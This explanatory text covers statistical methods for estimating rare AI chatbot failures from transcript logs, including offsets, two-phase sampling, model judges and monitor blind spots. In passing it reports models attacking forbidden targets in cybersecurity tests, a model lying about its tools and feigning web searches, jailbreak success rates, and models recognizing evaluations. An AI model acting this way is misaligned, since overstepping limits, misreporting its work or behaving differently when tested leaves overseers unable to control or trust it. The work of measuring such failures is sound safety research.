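A company that runs a chatbot keeps a log of *transcripts*, records of what the user and the model wrote and did. It doesn't know which transcripts contain a *failure*, such as harmful advice or a false claim to have finished a task, whereas a company that sells advertising knows which of its ads people clicked. To find failures, someone has to read the transcripts or run another model over them. Because failures are rare, developers look for them where they expect to find them. The resulting data sets are enriched with failures, and the sampling fractions are often unknown.

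### How developers collect failures

Developers describe their tests in *system cards*, the safety reports they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several ways of collecting failures. One test used prompts from *red-teaming*, in which people or programs attack a model to find its weaknesses. Here, the attackers were programs instructed to break the safeguards of earlier GPT models. Another test used conversations in which users had reported a factual error. For a third, OpenAI planted forbidden targets beside very hard tasks, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden targets in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none.

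In a December 2025 post on users' well-being, Anthropic describes testing its models on troubled conversations that people had shared through a feedback button. Classifiers are another source of such cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that rates the severity of misbehaviour in coding transcripts from 0 to 4, and people mainly review the transcripts rated 3 or 4.

Developers also make their tests hard on purpose. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 explains that recent models scored so close to perfect on the standard test that it no longer showed small improvements. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 also mentions new, harder tests. The Astra card warns that error rates on its hard prompts are "not representative of average production traffic" (ordinary use).

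Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published both kinds of rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

| Type of failure | Hard prompts | Ordinary use, per 100,000 responses | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 331 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,234 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 146 |
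| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

No single intercept correction could turn the first column of rates into the second. The order also differs, with failures involving sexual content less common than those involving violence on the hard prompts but eight times as common in ordinary use.

Hard prompts can also distort a comparison between models. Suppose that an old and a new model each fail on 1% of prompts, that their failures are unrelated, and that each always gives the same answer to the same prompt. If the developer tests both on prompts that the old model failed on, the old model fails every time and the new one 1% of the time. In epidemiological terms, the choice of model is the exposure, and the selection of prompts depends on it. OpenAI acknowledges that the earlier models' lower scores on its jailbreak prompts are expected for this reason.

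Developers have published few estimates of how common troubling conversations are. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these, with a warning that they may change materially as its methods improve:

| Possible signs of | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
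| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These are rates of difficult situations, in most of which the model may have responded well.

### One million transcripts

Take an invented log of 1,000,000 transcripts with 200 known failures. An engineer trains a detector on these 200 and 800 random others. If the 200 are all the failures in the log, f₁ = 1 and f₀ = 800/999,800, so the intercept correction, or *offset*, is

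$$\ln\frac{f_1}{f_0}=\ln 1{,}249.75=7.13$$

A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 in the training sample. Dividing by 1,249.75 gives odds of 0.0072 in the log, or a probability of about 0.7%.

| Detector's score | Probability of failure in the log |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.08% |
| 0.90 | 0.7% |
| 0.99 | 7.3% |
| 0.999 | 44% |

If the detector is a neural network, she should also recalibrate it.

Developers rarely know every failure. If every failure was equally likely to be found, the corrected score is the probability of a *known* failure, and dividing it by the share of failures found gives the probability of any failure. If the 200 known failures were half of the total, a score of 0.90 would correspond to a 1.4% probability of failure.

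### Long conversations

Testers may find some failures more readily than others. Suppose that a fifth of the transcripts are long, that length has no effect on the risk, and that the log really contains 625 failures. Testers find 80% of the failures in long conversations but only 20% of those in short ones:

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| Failures | 125 | 500 |
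| Known failures | 100 | 100 |
| Random others | 160 | 640 |

The odds ratio for length is (100 × 640)/(100 × 160), or 4, although the true value is 1. This calculation uses the selection-bias formula from the coffee study, with known failures as the cases. Subtracting the offset of 7.13 cannot correct the bias. After the subtraction, the detector estimates a risk of 0.05% for long conversations and 0.0125% for short ones, while the true risk is 0.0625% for both.

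In a 2025 report, OpenAI describes a test set of long conversations about self-harm and suicide, which it selected because a model was more likely to fail in them. They are useful for checking whether a model remains safe over a long exchange. But training a detector on them without including similar long conversations that went well would teach it to treat length as a sign of failure.

### Failures that no classifier flagged

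Now suppose that the 200 known failures all came from the 5% of transcripts that a classifier had flagged. The engineer wants to know what it missed, so she reads 2,000 random transcripts from the 950,000 without a flag and finds no failures. If the failure rate among them were 0.15%, she would have had about a 5% chance of that result. The 95% upper bound is therefore about

$$\frac{3}{2{,}000}\times950{,}000=1{,}425\ \text{missed failures}$$

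The 200 known failures could be as few as 12% of the total. To bring the upper bound on missed failures down to 200, she would have to read 14,250 transcripts and find no failures. Testing the detector on held-out flagged failures would not reveal the problem, because the same classifier selected those failures too.

In the GPT-5.5 card, the monitor gave a rating of 3 or more in 97.6% of attempts on 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labelled as severity 3, with ten attempts per transcript. On 63 borderline transcripts, the figure was 69%. To imitate a new kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI removed each category from the monitor's instructions in turn. Fewer than half of the severity-3 transcripts then still received a 3, though 95% received at least a 2. If people read only the transcripts rated 3 or 4, they would miss most failures of a new kind. OpenAI is developing further stages of monitoring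 to pick out unusual transcripts with lower ratings.

Also reading a small random sample of the transcripts rated 0 to 2 would turn this into a proper two-phase design with known weights.

### Failures from tests, detectors for deployment

Suppose instead that the 200 failures came from red-team tests, and the engineer wants to use the detector on ordinary traffic. The source population is then the log of test transcripts, because only a test could have produced these cases, but she wants to draw conclusions about the deployment log.

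If she takes her 800 controls from the deployment log, the detector can separate the two groups by recognizing tests. Williams and colleagues had a model classify transcripts as evaluations or real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of those from real use. At those rates, "looks like a test" would have an odds ratio of roughly 1,600 in the engineer's sample, even if looking like a test had nothing to do with failure.

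She should therefore draw controls from test transcripts in which the model behaved well. The fitted slopes then describe the test log, and they apply to deployment only if the same features distinguish failures in deployment. The offset of 7.13 does not give deployment probabilities. To estimate those, she needs labels for a random sample of deployment transcripts, much as Gail and colleagues needed incidence rates from outside their study.

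Small changes to a test can greatly affect the failure rate. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access.

Williams and colleagues use real conversations instead of test prompts. They take a random sample of conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the new model write the next response. A grading model then looks for failures. Because the sample is random, the failure rate needs no offset. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of prohibited content in ordinary use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the hard prompts did so in 7.

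Predicting the size of the rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did not predict rates better than simply assuming they would stay the same as for the previous model (p = 0.66). It did better than estimates based on the hard prompts (p = 0.047), but the team had corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the outcomes and does not treat that result as confirmatory. The worst forecast was for the model using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. The team attributes most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

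OpenAI repeated the method with 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. The monitor rated 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's at 3 or higher, a ratio of 0.47. Because there are so few events, the 95% interval is wide, about 0.31 to 0.70 if we treat the flagged responses as independent.

### Many model judgements and a few expert labels

A *model judge* can grade every transcript cheaply but makes mistakes, while an expert can read only a few. This is a two-phase design in which the judge's verdict is the cheap measurement. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) combines the two. Let fᵢ be the judge's verdict on transcript i (1 for a failure) and yᵢ the expert's. With N transcripts in the log and n random expert labels, the estimated failure rate is

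$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{\text{all}}f_i+\frac1n\sum_{\text{labelled}}(y_i-f_i)$$

The second term estimates the judge's average error and removes it, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator (*PPI is the Difference Estimator*, 2026). The estimate's precision depends on how much y − f varies. If half of all transcripts were failures and the judge classified 90% of transcripts correctly, the variance of y − f would be about 0.10, compared with 0.25 for y alone, and 2,000 expert labels would give the same precision as 5,000 without the judge.

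When failures are rare, the judge can make the estimate worse. Suppose that the log contains 625 failures, and the judge flags 500 of them along with 9,500 harmless transcripts. OpenAI compares its own monitoring to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. With 2,000 expert labels, the choices are:

| Method | Standard error of the estimated 625 |
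|---|---|
| Random expert labels, ignoring the judge | 559 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2,184 |
| The same, giving the judge a weight of 0.05 | 548 |
| 1,000 labels from flagged and 1,000 from unflagged transcripts | 358 |
| 328 from flagged and 1,672 from unflagged (Neyman allocation) | 296 |

The false alarms make y − f vary far more than y does. A later version of the method, PPI++, chooses the judge's weight from the data, which prevents most of this added variance but improves the estimate little here. Using the judge to decide which transcripts the experts read helps much more.

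An analyst who samples flagged and unflagged transcripts at different rates must weight the correction. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives a weighted version for surveys that multiplies each respondent's residual by a design weight. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) connects prediction-powered inference to sampling in waves and cites Chen and Lumley's work on optimal designs. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) also draws on two-phase methods from epidemiology.

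Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, let the chance of an expert label vary from record to record. If πᵢ is that chance and ξᵢ is 1 for labelled records and 0 for the rest, the estimate becomes

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_i\left[f_i+\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}(y_i-f_i)\right]$$

The method gives a higher πᵢ to records for which the model's predictions are less certain. This applies the idea of Neyman allocation to single records instead of groups. Zrnic and Candès tested it on opinion surveys, census data and protein data, and found that it needed far fewer labels than methods that choose in advance which records to label.

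This method works badly if the judge is confidently wrong, as weighting does with a poor pilot model, because a single harmful transcript can then have an enormous weight. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) addresses this problem of poor uncertainty scores, which can make the estimates very noisy. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) instead learns a smooth rule for converting each item's uncertainty score into its probability of being labeled. Its tests included estimating odds ratios for breast cancer subtypes, using a model that predicted the subtype from tissue images.

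### Correcting the judge's error rates

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) instead corrects the share of transcripts that the judge flags. Experts label a *calibration set* to estimate how often the judge is right about positive cases (its *sensitivity*) and negative ones (its *specificity*). The analyst then applies the same formula used for an expert's errors in the Wilms tumour section.

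The calibration set can contain any mix of failures and non-failures, because the judge's sensitivity is estimated only from the failures and its specificity only from the non-failures. But the failures in the set must resemble those in the log. If they all came from cases the judge had flagged, its sensitivity would appear to be 100%.

In the log with 625 failures, the judge's specificity is 99.05%. Estimating it from a calibration set with 1,000 non-failures would give a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. That is almost five times the true failure rate of 0.0625%, so the method is too imprecise to estimate the rate of failures this rare.

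It suits benchmarks with more errors, but comparisons between models need care. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying one model's calibration to another without justification. Suppose two models each fail 20% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of the first model's failures but only 70% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes more persuasively. If the judge's specificity is 95% for both, applying the first model's calibration to both gives corrected failure rates of 20% and 15%, so the second model wrongly looks safer. Epidemiologists would say that this comparison violates the comparable-accuracy principle. The paper recommends reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model, with confidence intervals. It also found that when two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can make the worse one look better.

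### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds to it with a given harmful behaviour. A query with a probability of one in a million will probably never cause a failure in a test, but if users send it a million times, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure.

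Each query has some probability of eliciting a given behaviour from a model. "Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" reports that the largest of these probabilities in a set of queries grows predictably with the size of the set. Extrapolating this trend could predict behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis in sets up to 1,000 times larger than those tested. William Fithian, who co-invented local case-control sampling, co-wrote the paper. The method is not two-phase sampling, because no expert reads a sample from the larger set. It assumes that future queries resemble the tested ones and that the trend continues.

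Williams and colleagues also suggest oversampling conversations where such failures are likely and then correcting for the sampling. This would be close to a case-control or two-phase design, but they propose it only as future work.

### Where the analogy with epidemiology is weak

Researchers have compared simulated deployments with real failure rates. They have also used language models to test methods for correcting judges' errors and for forecasting rare behaviour. The advice about offsets, controls and expert labels in the transcript example is inferred from epidemiology and related fields. The algebra holds for any records that meet its conditions, but AI logs can violate those conditions in ways that patient records seldom do.

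Failures cluster by prompt and by user. In OpenAI's figures, 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Assuming the average user sends 30 messages a week, affected users would average about four such messages each. In the transcript example, the odds ratio of 4 for length has a 95% interval of 2.9 to 5.5 if the 200 known failures are independent. If they were 20 prompts repeated ten times each, the interval would be about 1.6 to 9.8. The engineer should keep all copies of a prompt together when she divides the data for training and testing, or the detector will look better than it is. The bound of 1,425 remains valid despite clustering because she drew the 2,000 transcripts at random from a fixed log, but clustering makes it less reliable for next month's users.

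Models and users also change quickly. The breast cancer rates in the Gail model took a decade or more to go out of date. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate at which the model lied about its tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 responses. A detector with an offset from the older log would give probabilities about a third of the true ones, even if its slopes were still correct. For the typical failure, Williams and colleagues found more variation during one model's deployment than between successive models, though OpenAI had also changed the models' instructions during that time. New models can also fail in ways that don't appear in the old log.

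Experts often disagree about what counts as a failure. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether responses to people in distress were desirable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. GPT-5.5 had a lower safety score for hate than GPT-5.4 (86.8% compared with 94.3%), but OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. Lumley could check tumour readings against later relapses, but for many AI failures no later event shows who was right.

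Attackers adapt to the model and to any detector. In one set of tests, they had an 8.5% chance of getting malicious instructions past Astra at least once in 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The risk depends on how often people try, and someone who finds a prompt that works can reuse or share it. A detector trained on last month's attacks may miss new ones written to avoid it.

The model's behaviour may also change when it recognizes a test. Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 0.76% for the mix of models in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned this possibility, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This gives some reassurance about the comparison, but a model could recognize a test without mentioning it.
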